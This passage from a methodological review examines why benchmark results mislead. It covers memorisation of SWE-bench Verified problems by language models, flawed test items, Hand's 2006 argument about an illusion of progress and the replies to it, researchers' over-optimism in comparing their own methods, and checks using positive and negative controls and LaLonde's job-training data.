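OpenAI then gave GPT-5 the full answer to each problem and up to 15 turns to draw details out of GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. All three could reproduce the human programmer's fix, or exact wording from the problem, for at least some of the 500 problems. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash gave details of one fix, including the exact pattern for checking user names, from only the problem's identification number.

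An interrogator that has the answers might reveal them, so OpenAI used another model to check for this in the strongest cases, and people reviewed the published examples. These examples are convincing evidence that the models had memorised some problems, but they do not show how many of the 500 each model had memorised, or how many points this added to its score. OpenAI reports only that a model was more likely to solve a problem it had seen in training.

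When a large test set is reused, luck raises the best score very little, as Kaggle's records show. But with contamination, a model trained on the answers can do well on a test set of any size. The remedies are to write new problems, keep them private, or protect the published files so that they stay out of training data. It is too late for that with older benchmark datasets such as the iris and Pima tables, because copies are all over the web. A language model that does well on them may have memorized them.

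### Mistakes, easy cases and ceilings

OpenAI also had at least six software engineers review each of the 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these problems.

- In 35.5% of the 138, the tests rejected correct fixes because they insisted on details of the programmer's own solution. One set of tests looked for a function with the name `get_annotation`, which the problem never mentioned.
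- In 18.8%, the tests checked for things outside the description. One programmer had fixed three faults at once, and the tests covered all three, but the description mentioned only one.
- The other 5.1% had various other problems.

This makes 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the 500, even if the 362 that OpenAI did not review are all sound. The research group Epoch AI had earlier estimated the error rate at 5 to 10%, a figure it gives in *SWE-bench Verified*, its page on how it runs the test. Both figures are for the cleaned version of the benchmark, for which three experts had checked every problem.

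If the 82 problems are impossible without inside knowledge, a model that wasn't trained on the answers can't score above about 84%. In February 2026 the record was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. Near this ceiling, differences between models' scores depend increasingly on which models have memorized answers, because a model that has done so can pass a badly written test that an equally skilled model would otherwise fail.

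OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. In July 2026 it published an audit of that test too, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) argues that nobody should publish a leaderboard without an audit trail that includes the results of any audit, the hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked answers, and a second score on a cleaner subset of the problems. Maintainers of older benchmark datasets could publish most of this as well, and it was needed for the German credit data, whose documentation is muddled.

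The usual mistake in an ordinary dataset is a wrong label, which also limits the score a perfect classifier can get. If 2% of the test labels are wrong, a perfect classifier scores 98%, and one that scores 99% has learned to predict some of the wrong labels.

Wrong labels in the training data do a different kind of damage, which Hand works out. Suppose a bank refuses any loan with a default risk of 10% or more, because a default costs it far more than a lost customer. In its records, 5% of the customers who repaid appear as defaulters, and 5% of the defaulters appear as having repaid. If a customer's true risk is p, the risk that shows up in the records is

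$$p^* = 0.95\,p + 0.05\,(1-p) = 0.05 + 0.9\,p.$$

This reaches 10% when p is only 5.6%, so a method that learns the records perfectly will turn away everyone with a true risk between 5.6% and 10%. If the two kinds of mistake cost the same, the bank would set its cutoff at 50%, where p* and p are equal, and the wrong labels would not cause this error. Many comparisons of classifiers assume equal costs, so they would miss the problem.

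Some datasets are so easy that ordinary methods do almost as well as good ones. The computer scientist Robert Holte made this point in 1993 with the simplest possible decision tree, which uses a single variable. His *Elaboration on Two Points* (2006), a reply to Hand, gives this tree's accuracy on 15 well-known datasets. On iris, it identifies the species correctly 91.9% of the time, and a tree with two successive splits is correct 95.7% of the time. The second tree misclassifies only about six flowers, so other methods have little room to improve on it.

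At the other extreme, decision trees with one or two questions did slightly worse on the breast cancer and hepatitis datasets than always guessing the more common outcome. A more elaborate method may do better there, but differences between methods on such data are likely to be mostly noise.

The best accuracy on MNIST, 99.87%, means 13 mistakes on 10,000 test images. Chance alone would typically change that count by three or four from one test set to another, so a new method that makes 11 mistakes gives little evidence of an improvement.

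### Hand's "illusion of progress"

Even a dataset with perfect labels and no history of reuse can mislead, because it describes one population at one time. This is the main argument of Hand's 2006 paper. He had worked for years on credit scoring, where banks predict which customers will repay a loan, and he thought much of the reported progress in classification would disappear when the methods were used in practice.

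His argument begins with how little the newer methods had left to gain. He took a random sample of ten datasets from a large survey of published results. For each one he compared the lowest error rate that anyone had reported with that of linear discriminant analysis, the method that R. A. Fisher had illustrated on the irises in 1936. It separates classes with straight boundaries. Hand measured what share of the possible improvement over always guessing the most common class the old method achieved:

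$$\frac{m_0 - m_L}{m_0 - m_T},$$

where m₀ is the error rate of guessing, m_L that of the linear method and m_T that of the best method. The share was never below 85%, and for most of the datasets it was above 90%. Half of the ten are shown here.

| Dataset | Guessing | Linear discriminant | Best published result | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pima | 35.0% | 22.1% | 19.8% | 85% |
| Vehicle | 75.0% | 21.6% | 14.5% | 88% |
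| Segmentation | 76.0% | 8.3% | 1.4% | 91% |
| Breast cancer (Wisconsin) | 34.5% | 3.8% | 2.6% | 96% |
| Heart disease (Cleveland) | 56.0% | 14.1% | 14.1% | 100% |

Early steps tend to bring most of the gain. Suppose that every predictor has a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome and with every other predictor. The first predictor explains 25% of the variation in the outcome. The second adds about 8 percentage points, the third about 4, and the fourth 2.5, because each mostly repeats information in the earlier ones.

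Hand then argues that such small late gains will disappear when the methods are applied to real problems. His main evidence is a set of 92,258 two-year personal loans that a large British bank made between 1993 and 1997. He trained a linear classifier and a decision tree on every other customer among the first 5,000, then applied both to customers not used in training, up to the 60,000th. The tree was better at first, but its advantage began to shrink at around the 40,000th customer.

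The bank could not have used the tree from the start, because it learns how a two-year loan turned out only after two years. By the time it knew the results for its first 5,000 customers and could start using the tree, it would already be dealing with roughly the 40,000th, about when the tree's advantage ran out.

Hand's paper describes other mismatches besides this kind of drift. A bank sees whether a customer repays only if it granted the loan, so its repayment records leave out everyone it turned down. The classes can also be arbitrary, since a bank may count customers as defaulters after three missed months today and after four next year. Analysts often fit a method by one criterion, judge it by another, and use it for a purpose that calls for a third. Hand advised analysts who know little about such problems to prefer simple methods, because the broad features of a population are more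 likely to last than the fine ones.

### The replies, and Hand's answer

Jerome Friedman, a Stanford statistician who has invented several widely used methods, wrote one of several replies that the journal published with the paper. His *Comment* (Friedman, 2006) accepts most of Hand's premises but not his conclusion. On more than half of the same ten datasets, the linear method made at least 45% more errors than the best one, and on the segmentation data it made nearly six times as many. If a machine that reads postal codes makes twice as many errors, he writes, the post office pays twice as much to deal with the misdirected mail. He had never seen a problem in which the cost followed Hand's measure of the share of gain.

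Friedman admits that picking the best published result for each dataset makes the newer methods look better than they are, by an unknown amount. The best score is again partly luck, so some of the gap between the linear method and the winners is probably not real. This makes Hand's case stronger than the table suggests.

He also denies that old methods cope better with change. Unrepresentative data should be fitted less closely, and most modern methods have a setting that lets an analyst who expects drift do this. Older methods may have no such setting, and they fail completely when there are more variables than cases, as often happens in genetics.

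Holte agrees with Hand that complexity usually brings diminishing returns, and his 15 datasets mostly support this. In ten of them, adding a second question to the decision tree improved accuracy less than the first had, but in four it improved accuracy more. On one of these four, the first question raised accuracy by 14 points and the second by another 21, so an analyst who stopped at the simplest tree would sometimes lose a lot of accuracy.

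Holte disagrees about uncertainty. He argues that a small difference between classifiers can matter even when an analyst doesn't know how common each class will be or what each kind of mistake will cost. He and his colleague Chris Drummond combine these unknowns into one number between 0 and 1 and plot each classifier's expected cost against it. On a Japanese credit dataset, an elaborate tree had the lower expected cost when this number was below about 0.45, and the one-question tree had the lower expected cost above it. The analyst therefore knows when the difference favors each tree. Holte concedes that the technique does not help if the cases within a class change, as when a bank's defaulters become a different kind of customer.

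In *Comment*, Robert Stine (2006) thought Hand's calculation with equal correlations proved little, and invented four predictors that behave in the opposite way. Added one at a time, they explain 3%, 11%, 24% and then 100% of the variation, because their noise cancels out only when all four are included. He writes that artificial examples can support any argument, and that he had hoped for more real failures.

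Yet he supplied one himself. He had helped a company predict which job applicants would do well, and the usual checks on held-out data confirmed that the effects were real. It took two years to see which employees succeeded, and the model turned out to be a disappointment. By then the economy had changed, different people were applying, and the company had redesigned its application form around the questions the model had shown to be important.

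In his *Rejoinder* (2006), Hand agrees that there had been substantial advances and says that he and Friedman are describing the same glass as half empty and half full. He grants that the ratio of error rates may be the right measure for postal codes, where the population hardly changes. Where the population does change, he would not put much trust even in a tenfold reduction in error from 0.1% to 0.01%, since a slight shift could wipe it out. He asks how often anyone uses tools like Holte's. He suspects it is easier to refine a classifier than to find out how the sample differs from the people the classifier will be used on.

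Hand also explains why he can't easily provide the examples Stine wanted. If he showed a simple method beating a complex one under drift, somebody would respond with a more complex method that allows for drift, and it would win. His claim concerns cases where nobody saw the drift coming, which makes it hard to refute and also hard to support with anything beyond experience. Gayler, a credit-scoring specialist, offered some reassuring outside evidence in another reply. Hand reports that lenders regularly try new methods, and would profit greatly from even a slightly better one, but rarely put them into everyday use.

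Later work on ImageNet partly tests the argument, in a field where the gains had been much larger. On new photographs that differed only slightly from the old ones, the best classifier's lead over AlexNet grew from 26.4 points to 28.2, but its 0.4-point lead over the fourth-best classifier disappeared. Hand thought that most of the claims made for sophisticated new classifiers rested on differences about as small as the second.

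## How choices in a comparison favour the new method

Hand distrusted small gains because real populations change. Small gains are also the easiest to produce by accident. An inventor who compares her method with others has to choose the datasets, the performance measure, the rival methods, the settings for each method and a way of combining the results. Each choice can be reasonable and still slightly favour her method. The combined effect is over-optimism, the amount by which a method's reported performance exceeds its performance in independent tests.

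### Winners in their own papers

Boulesteix, Lauer and Eugster (2013), in *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences*, screened about 5,100 articles from seven journals in bioinformatics, computational statistics and machine learning. They found 55 that compared classification methods on real data. Of these, 43 introduced a new method, and none reported that the new method was worse than the existing ones. About a third claimed that the new method was better in general. The others claimed similar accuracy, and about half of them also claimed another advantage, such as speed. The remaining 12 articles only compared existing methods, and five of those named no clear winner.

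Some of this is to be expected, because inventors drop ideas that fail, but Boulesteix and colleagues describe how this habit can mislead readers. Suppose ten teams try the same idea, and it does not work. Eight get disappointing results and publish nothing. The ninth gets a good result by luck, and the tenth adjusts the method until it wins. Readers then see two papers in favour of the idea and none against it.

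*On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods* (Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2021) tried to separate over-optimism from real progress by looking at how the same two methods compared in different papers. Suppose the paper that introduces method B compares it with an older method, A. Someone who later invents method C and compares it with both wants C to win, but has no stake in whether B beats A. The team collected such pairs from 27 papers on cleaning up the raw data from a chip that measures chemical marks on human DNA. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the newer method of the pair performed better, with ties counting as half.

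| Unit of comparison | In the paper that introduced the newer method | In later papers by others |
|---|---|---|
| Whole papers | 18 of 19 (94.7%) | 49.5 of 77 (64.3%) |
| Separate experiments within papers | 136.5 of 164 (83.2%) | 408.5 of 667 (61.2%) |

Newer methods won more than half of the later comparisons with older ones, so the field had probably made some progress, though much less than the inventors' own papers suggest. Inventors reported that their method lost about one in six of the individual experiments, but they nearly always concluded that it was better overall.

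The figures are rough. The person who extracted them knew which papers introduced the newer method and expected those papers to favour it. The team counted only which method was ahead, not by how much. They could not calculate confidence intervals because the same papers and methods appear in many comparisons. Later authors may also have run both A and B carelessly, since neither was their main interest.

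### Making a poor method look good

Jelizarow, Guillemot and colleagues (2010), in *Over-optimism in bioinformatics*, showed how such a gap can arise by working with a method of their own that had failed. The method predicts a patient's disease status from the activity of thousands of genes. It modifies linear discriminant analysis by using a database of genes that work together in the body. The idea sounded promising but did not improve predictions. The team then looked for ways to make it seem as if it had, on four public datasets with between 22 and 286 patients each. The results for the smallest dataset, on a form of leukaemia, show the steps:

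1. *Settings.* The team could choose the genes for the analysis in three ways and keep 100, 200, 500 or 1,000 of them. Across these 12 combinations the error rate ranged from 27.4% down to 15.9%, so they kept the best combination.
2. *Variants of the method.* They had thought of ten variants, most of which differ in how they treat genes that belong to no known group or to several. The best variant lowered the error rate to 12.9%.
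3. *Competitors.* The new method beat a close relative, which ignores the links between genes, by 1.7 percentage points. It beat a support vector machine, a standard classifier, by 26.9 points. An author could choose which of these to emphasise.
4. *Datasets.* The advantage was far larger here than on the other three datasets, so an author could publish this one alone.

The team then took the variant and settings that had performed best on each dataset and tested them on the others. Each column of the table gives the error rates on one dataset, and bold marks the rate on the dataset the team used for tuning.

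| Dataset used for tuning | Leukaemia, 72 patients | Leukaemia, 22 patients | Breast cancer, 286 patients | Prostate cancer, 102 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leukaemia, 72 patients | **2.5%** | 18.0% | 34.5% | 15.2% |
| Leukaemia, 22 patients | 7.9% | **12.9%** | 36.3% | 14.1% |
| Breast cancer, 286 patients | 2.9% | 22.1% | **34.2%** | 11.5% |
| Prostate cancer, 102 patients | 3.3% | 27.4% | 38.4% | **7.8%** |

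The bold figure is the lowest in every column. On the dataset with 22 patients, tuning on other datasets raised the error rate from 12.9% to between 18.0% and 27.4%. Not all of this is bias, because the best number of genes may differ between diseases, and a careful analyst would choose it for each dataset using only the training cases. But the choice among the ten variants is different, because an inventor publishes one variant and other people then use it on their own data.

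In principle she could also use cross-validation to choose the variant, repeating the choice inside each training set. Jelizarow and colleagues doubt that this works in practice, because inventors try variants one after another over several months, often after comments at conferences, and forget some of the early ones. Testing the finished method on datasets that played no part in its development avoids this problem.

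### How honest authors arrive at biased results

Few researchers go through these steps on purpose. In the doctoral thesis *Optimistic bias in the evaluation of statistical methods*, Sauer (2025) argues that the bias arises when knowledge about the likely result influences the design of the comparison and the paper does not mention this influence. An author may switch to another measure after seeing the scores. Without seeing any scores, she may also choose data with many variables because she knows that her method handles them well. People tend to interpret ambiguous situations in the way that suits their hopes, so she can sincerely believe that she made each choice for technical reasons.

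An inventor also knows her own method best. She is more likely to look for a coding mistake when it gives a strange result than when a competing method does. Testing on new data does not fix this, because any mistake in the competing method's code is still there in the second test.

Unequal effort can create an advantage even between equally good methods. Suppose the statistician with the blood-pressure data tries 20 settings of her method on the 300 test patients and reports the best, but runs a random forest once with its default settings. Suppose too that each of these 21 versions would get 15% of patients wrong in the long run. The standard error of one score is 2.1 points, and the best of 20 independent scores lies on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean. With a correlation of 0.6 between the scores, as in the earlier calculation for image classifiers, her method would appear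 to be ahead by

$$1.87\times 2.1\times\sqrt{1-0.6}\approx 2.5 \text{ points.}$$

Settings of one method probably resemble each other more than that. With a correlation of 0.9, the false lead would be about 1.2 points.

She can remove this luck by choosing the settings on the training data. If she does this only for her own method, it may still beat random forests. That lead will be real for people who use random forests with the default settings, but it will mislead people who tune them.

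### One benchmark, 288 rankings

The choices matter even after all the computing is done. Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues (2021), in *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options*, started from the finished results of a benchmark that Herrmann and others had published in 2020. (Sauer, the author of the thesis, was then publishing as Nießl.) The benchmark compared 13 methods for predicting how long cancer patients survive, using clinical information and several kinds of molecular measurement. It covered 18 datasets from one large public archive. The team kept the raw scores and varied four decisions:

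- *Which datasets to include (nine options).* They used all 18, or only those with a small or a large number of patients, of patients who had the event of interest, of clinical variables, or of variables in total. They split the datasets at the median each time, so every subset had 8 to 10 of them.
- *How to measure performance (two options).* The C-index measures how well a method puts patients in order of risk. The integrated Brier score also takes into account whether the predicted probabilities are right.
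- *What to do when a method fails on part of a dataset (four options).* Suppose a method has an average Brier score of 0.15 on the runs that work but fails in 30% of them, and that random guessing scores 0.25. One rule ignores the failures and gives the method 0.15. Another weights the two numbers by the failure rate and gives 0.18. A third counts the method as no better than guessing and gives 0.25. The original benchmark used the average if at most 20% of the runs failed and the guessing score otherwise, which here also gives 0.25.
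- *How to combine the datasets (four options).* They ranked the methods by mean score, by median score, by average rank, or by the number of datasets on which each came first.

These make 9 × 2 × 4 × 4 = 288 combinations, each giving a ranking of the same 13 methods. Eight methods came first in at least one ranking, and four others came second at best. Kaplan–Meier, a reference method that ignores patients' individual characteristics, came third at best. Ten of the 13 came last, or tied for last, in at least one ranking.

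In the AINET simulation, Pawel and colleagues had to change the data and drop a competing method to make AINET come out best. Here the team did not rerun any methods.

A researcher who wanted a particular winner would probably not try all 288 combinations, so Nießl and colleagues also imitated one who changes one decision at a time and keeps whatever helps a favourite method. She starts with the decisions that seem least important, changing the rule for failures first, then the way of combining datasets, then the measure, and finally the datasets. Eight of the 13 methods reached their best rank across the 288 combinations, and three more came within one place of it. Only two methods needed more than two changes.

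To see which decisions mattered most, the team used multidimensional unfolding, which plots every ranking and every method as a point on a map, with each ranking near the methods it places high. The rankings formed two clusters, one for each performance measure. Within each cluster they grouped roughly by the choice of datasets, with small and large datasets on opposite sides and the full set of 18 in between. The rule for handling failures usually mattered least. How results were combined across datasets usually mattered little too, although switching from the mean to the median caused the largest single change on the map. Rankings varied much less when performance was measured by the C-index than by the Brier score.

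The result is less alarming than it sounds. Many of the 13 methods performed about equally well, so a tiny change could reorder them, and a ranking does not show how small the gaps were. A model that used only the clinical variables also came first or second in about half of the rankings, while some others did so only in a few special cases, so the methods were not interchangeable. Nießl and colleagues add that other benchmarks may be more stable, and that statistical tests might give steadier conclusions than ranks, though researchers would still have to choose among tests.

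Some of the variation is also useful. People with small studies want to know if a method does best on datasets with few patients. That result misleads them only if the author tried several groups of datasets, found one where her method won, and wrote as if she had planned to study that group. The team recommends that authors publish the results of the alternatives next to their main analysis. This takes little extra work in a case like the team's, because every alternative uses scores that the author already has.

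### Testing methods on a rival's design

In these experiments, the researchers produced the misleading results on purpose. Nießl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods*, instead examined comparisons that inventors had published. They took two methods for the same task and tested each with the datasets, competitors and performance measures that the other's inventors had used. They call this cross-design validation.

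They did this for two tasks. The first was sorting patients with the same cancer into biologically different groups, with the methods PINSPlus and NEMO. The second was finding genes that are more active in one group of samples than in another, with SFMEB and MBCdeg. For each task, the team stopped searching after finding two papers with public code that ran, because so many others had missing files or broken links.

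| Method | Tested as its inventors had tested it | Tested as its rival's inventors had tested theirs |
|---|---|---|
| PINSPlus | Clearly ahead of its three competitors | Among the three worst at finding groups with different survival |
| NEMO | Ahead on most measures | Still ahead |
| SFMEB | Best in 13 of 15 simulated settings | Behind every competitor in 17 of 24 settings, clearly best in 5 |
| MBCdeg | Good when few genes differed, with some failures when many did | Behind every competitor in 10 of 15 settings, second in 4 |

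Three of the four methods therefore did worse. The team then changed the datasets, competitors and measures separately, and changing the datasets made the most difference. PINSPlus came first on survival with the datasets from its own paper, whatever the competitors and measures, but was among the worst with the datasets from NEMO's paper.

This is odd, because the datasets came from the same public archive, and all ten cancers in NEMO's paper were also among the 34 in PINSPlus's paper. Using their own version of the data, PINSPlus's inventors had found significant survival differences for nine of those ten. Much of the difference seems to come from how the two groups prepared the files. For one lung cancer, PINSPlus's inventors had 110 patients with 23,348 measurements of DNA methylation each, while NEMO's had 341 patients and kept only the 5,000 most variable measurements. Both ways of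 preparing the data look sensible, and neither group compared them in its paper.

The two groups of inventors also used different settings for SNF, the one competitor they had in common. The results differed considerably, but in no consistent direction. Mistakes did not always favour the inventors. In SFMEB's paper, a default option in a software package had inverted some performance scores. The mistake affected only SFMEB's competitors and helped them, so SFMEB's lead grew once the team corrected it.

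Over-optimism is one possible explanation for the worse results. The experimenters were also not experts in any of the four methods and kept the settings from the original papers, while the inventors might have chosen better ones for the new data. The designs also did not always test what a method was made for. SFMEB's main advantage is that it avoids the usual, error-prone step of making samples comparable before the analysis, but MBCdeg's simulations did not include the kind of data where that matters most. NEMO can handle patients with missing types of data, but the team left them out because PINSPlus cannot.

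The experiment covered four methods, with one new design for each, so it can't show which explanation is right. Sauer thinks this is hard to settle for any single paper. Several neutral teams would have to repeat the comparison with the same research question and about the same skill with each method, but papers rarely state the question precisely, and nobody can measure skill. She does cite an unusually frank remark that appears in a 2023 preprint but not in the published version. In it, MBCdeg's inventors explained that they had stressed the method's good performance because journals seldom accept a new method that shows no advantage.

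NEMO, the one method that held up, was tested with the least flexible study design. Its inventors had added it to a benchmark they had already published, so they could not choose new datasets or measures to suit it.

### Weak baselines

An inventor can also make her method look better by comparing it with weak alternatives. She may leave out the best existing method because its software is hard to use or because earlier papers left it out too. Or she may include it but run it with settings that don't suit the data.

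Research on recommender systems, which suggest films or products to customers, is a well-known example. One older technique finds the customers whose past choices most resemble yours and recommends what they liked. Its performance depends on how many similar customers it uses and how it measures similarity, so it is easier to beat if an author doesn't tune these settings. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (2019), Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach examined 18 recent neural-network methods from leading conferences. They could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort. Properly tuned older, simple methods often beat six of the seven. The seventh beat the simple methods but did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear model.

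These results are old, so they are weak evidence about recommender systems in 2026. But the same thing can happen in any field, because one weak comparison leads to others. Sauer points out that a method with an undeserved reputation soon becomes a competitor in other papers. A later author can then beat the apparent state of the art without beating a well-tuned version of the older method.

A similar dispute arose over deep learning for ordinary tables of data. According to *Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation* (Ebiele, Bendechache and Brennan, 2026), Shwartz-Ziv and Armon showed in 2022 that methods based on decision trees beat several specialised neural networks on the datasets that the networks' inventors had used. A later paper that favoured a neural method searched a narrower range of settings for the tree methods than an earlier benchmark had.

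Ebiele and colleagues suspected the same problem in their own field, feature selection, which means choosing the few variables to keep before fitting a model. For each of 28 studies from 1994 to 2025, they calculated a win rate, the share of datasets on which a new method beat every competitor. The average win rate was 78%. It fell from 100% in the five studies before 2010 to 68.5% in the 2020s, as the average study grew from 3.4 datasets and 2.6 competitors to 11 datasets and 7.7 competitors.

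The win rate fell partly because it is harder to beat eight competitors than three. If all the methods in the recent studies had been equally good, the new ones would have come first on only about 15% of datasets. They came first on 68.5%, which must reflect real improvement, selective choices or both, and the win rate alone cannot show which. The way wins were counted also favoured the new methods. A paper with several new methods scored a win if any of them came first, and where a paper reported several set-ups, the team counted the one with the most wins. The numbers of datasets, competitors and new methods together explained only a third of the variation in win rates.

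Their more worrying finding is that only 6 of the 28 studies reported how well the model predicted with all the variables, so readers of the other 22 cannot tell whether it would have predicted just as well without selection. Ebiele and colleagues conclude that most new methods beat their competitors but not the full set of variables. Their own figures do not support this, since in those six studies the new methods beat the full set on 74% of the datasets on average.

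### Choosing the datasets to show

Authors can leave out datasets as easily as baselines. Ebiele and colleagues point to nci9, a difficult cancer dataset with nine classes that appears in only four of their 28 studies. Only one recent study gives accuracies on it, and there the new method got 58.3% of cases right, while an older competitor got 60%. The study included nci9 anyway. Readers would have had no reason to notice if it had been left out, and the new method's average accuracy would have been 87.6% over the remaining seven datasets instead of 84.0% over all eight.

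Authors can make a forecasting method look better by choosing which datasets to report. In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, Roque, Soares and colleagues (2025) compared forecasting methods on a varied collection of datasets. Most studies in the field report results on four datasets. By choosing which four to report, an author could make 46% of the methods look like the best and 77% look like one of the top three. Recent deep learning methods were more sensitive to the choice of datasets than classical ones.

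In *There are no Champions in Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2025), Brigato, Morand and colleagues reached a similar conclusion without selectively choosing datasets. They trained more than 3,500 neural networks on 14 datasets and found that slight changes to the experimental set-up or the performance measure undermined the belief that each new method improved on the last.

Testing on more datasets leaves less room for such choices. When Nießl and colleagues drew random subsets of the 18 survival datasets, the method rankings differed most from those on the full set when the subsets were smallest. In the forecasting study by Roque and colleagues, testing on six datasets instead of three was about 40% less likely to identify the wrong method as the best.

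## Testing a method when the true answer is unknown

Adding datasets to a comparison helps only if the researcher can score the methods on each one. She can score predictions because the data contain the right answers, but the data in the hospital example don't contain the drug's true effect on blood pressure, so she can't score estimates of it.

Other tasks have the same problem. If a researcher uses a clustering method to sort patients by type of disease, the records contain no correct type to compare with. If a significance test finds a difference between two groups, she can't look up whether the difference is real.

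Checking a model's predictions is a poor substitute for checking its estimate of an effect. Suppose half of the patients take a drug that lowers their blood pressure by 8 units, and blood pressure varies between patients with a standard deviation of 20 units for other reasons. The drug adds 8² × ½ × ½ = 16 to a variance of 400, so it accounts for about 4% of the total variance. A model that ignores the drug would therefore predict almost as well as one that gets its effect exactly right. Boulesteix and colleagues, who want statisticians to choose their methods on better evidence, concede in a reply to the blog post *Statisticians don’t use statistical evidence to decide what statistical methods to use* that real datasets provide such evidence more easily for prediction than for estimation.

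Re-analysing a familiar dataset doesn't show which method is most accurate. If three methods estimate a drug's effect at 5, 8 and 11 units, doctors might find all three believable. When many papers have already analysed the data, the answer closest to theirs is likely to seem the most plausible, as with the outliers in the stack loss data.

### Positive and negative controls

The statistician Terry Speed once explained his way of checking a method to some statisticians, who looked lost. When he asked them how they would tell whether a method works in practice, the loudest answer was "By simulation!" In a 2012 column for the Institute of Mathematical Statistics, "Does it work in practice?", he argued that a simulation can be only as good as our ability to imitate every feature of real data that affects the method, and we never know what all those features are. With real data, researchers usually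 have to rely on indirect arguments, for instance that their estimates have sensible signs and sizes.

His remedy comes from laboratory biology. A negative control is a quantity that the researcher knows, or has good reason to expect, to be zero, and a positive control is one that she knows is not zero. Although she may not know the answer to her main question, she can check whether the method gets the controls right.

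Speed's example was the microarray, a chip that measures how active thousands of genes are in a tissue sample. The readings also depend on factors researchers don't want to study, such as the laboratory or the batch of chips. Jacob, Gagnon-Bartsch and Speed (2015) warn in the abstract of their paper on correcting gene expression data that unwanted variation of this kind can create false associations and hide real ones.

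Suppose a researcher compares 10,000 genes in tissue from ten women and ten men, and the laboratory measured most of the women's samples a week before the men's. She needs a method that removes differences caused by the week of measurement and keeps differences between the sexes.

Her positive controls are genes on the sex chromosomes. Women's cells have a very active gene called XIST, and only men have a Y chromosome. In the female breast cells of *Parallelized multidimensional analytic framework applied to mammary epithelial cells uncovers regulatory principles*, XIST read about 9.6 and genes on the Y chromosome about 1.2. Each unit on this scale is a doubling, so the XIST reading was some 340 times higher. For negative controls she takes housekeeping genes, which cells need for basic upkeep and which should differ little between the sexes. At the 5% level, a sound test should still flag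 about 20 of 400 such genes by chance. Here are some made-up results:

| Analysis | Housekeeping genes flagged, of 400 | Sex-linked genes flagged, of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 170 | 29 |
| Correction A | 23 | 36 |
| Correction B | 19 | 5 |

Without a correction, the difference between the weeks produces many false alarms. Correction B looks best on the housekeeping genes, but it has removed the real differences along with the unwanted ones. Jacob and colleagues warn that this can happen when the real and unwanted differences are correlated. The researcher can tell that Correction A is the better choice without knowing the true answer for the other 9,560 genes.

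A common check on real data, which Speed also mentions, is to draw a histogram of all the p-values. If 500 of the 10,000 genes truly differ, the p-values of the other 9,500 should spread evenly, with about 950 in each tenth of the range from 0 to 1, and the 500 should add a spike near zero. *A new normalization for Nanostring nCounter gene expression data* describes this shape and notes that it may not appear when a study covers only a few hundred genes chosen because they were likely to differ. A good shape proves little by itself, since a method that scrambled the data would produce a flat histogram.

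It can be hard to know whether the genes chosen as controls really are controls. The Nanostring paper and *Removing unwanted variation from large-scale RNA sequencing data with PRPS* both take the practical view that negative control genes need not be ideal if using them improves the results on various measures. Some of the genes in the PRPS paper come from the literature and others from the data under analysis. This is sensible for cleaning data, but it makes the controls weaker as a test. If a correction uses housekeeping genes to estimate the difference between the weeks, those genes should be expected to differ little between the weeks afterwards, so the researcher should hold some back for testing. Positive controls can also be too easy, since a method that detects a 340-fold difference may still miss one of 20%.

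### LaLonde's job-training data

Economists and medical researchers often estimate the effect of something that people chose for themselves, such as a training course. One way to test their methods is to compare the estimates with an effect already measured in a randomised trial. The economist Robert LaLonde did this in 1986. Imbens and Xu (2024), in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, retell his study and re-analyse the data.

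The National Supported Work programme gave up to a year of training to Americans with very poor job prospects, including former addicts, former offenders and high-school dropouts. The programme assigned places at random, so the trial gave a trustworthy benchmark. Training raised men's earnings in 1978 by $886 and women's in 1979 by $851. LaLonde kept the 297 trained men but replaced the 425 randomised controls with men from two national surveys. He then tested whether the standard methods of the time would recover the $886. The table gives some of his results for men.

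| Method | Randomised controls | First survey, 2,490 men | Second survey, 15,922 men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in 1978 earnings | $886 | −$15,578 | −$8,870 |
| Adjusted for age, schooling and race | $798 | −$8,067 | −$4,416 |
| Difference in earnings growth since 1975 | $847 | $425 | $1,714 |
| Earnings growth, adjusted for age | $856 | −$749 | $195 |
| Adjusted for everything on record | $662 | −$1,228 | −$805 |

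The choice of method hardly mattered when the comparison group was the trial's randomised controls, but it changed the answer by thousands of dollars when the comparison group was men from surveys. Tests of how well each model fitted gave little help in picking a good one. Men in the two survey groups had earned an average of about $19,000 and $14,000 in 1975, compared with $3,000 for the men in the trial.

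LaLonde also ran a negative control, which economists now call a placebo test. He estimated the effect of training on the men's 1975 earnings, which it could not have changed because it had not yet started. After adjusting for age, schooling and race, the estimate was −$21 with the randomised controls, but −$7,624 and −$4,654 with the two groups of survey men. This check needs no randomised trial, so an analyst who had only the survey men for comparison could have seen that something was wrong.

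In 1999 Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba reported a more hopeful result. From LaLonde's data on the men, they kept only those with a record of their 1974 earnings, which left 185 of the 297 trained men. In this group the trial's benchmark was $1,794, twice the original figure. They used propensity scores, which are estimates of each person's chance of getting the training given his characteristics, to find survey men comparable to the trainees. Their estimates came close to the benchmark.

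The data have since been reused many times. Most papers that test new methods on them use the same version, which combines the 185 trainees with the second survey. Researchers know that the right answer is $1,794, so they can hardly avoid noticing which settings produce it.

Imbens and Xu tried a range of newer methods on this version and on others. On the popular version, every estimate was positive and several were near $1,794. With the first survey, the estimates ran from $4 to $2,420. They then trimmed the samples to people with a close counterpart in the other group, which brought the estimates much closer to each other but not always to the trial's result. For the first survey, the trial's benchmark in the trimmed sample was $306, but all the estimates were negative. Most estimates for LaLonde's original men were also negative. Methods appear to recover the true effect unusually well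 on the popular version, and Imbens and Xu suspect that it has given researchers false confidence.

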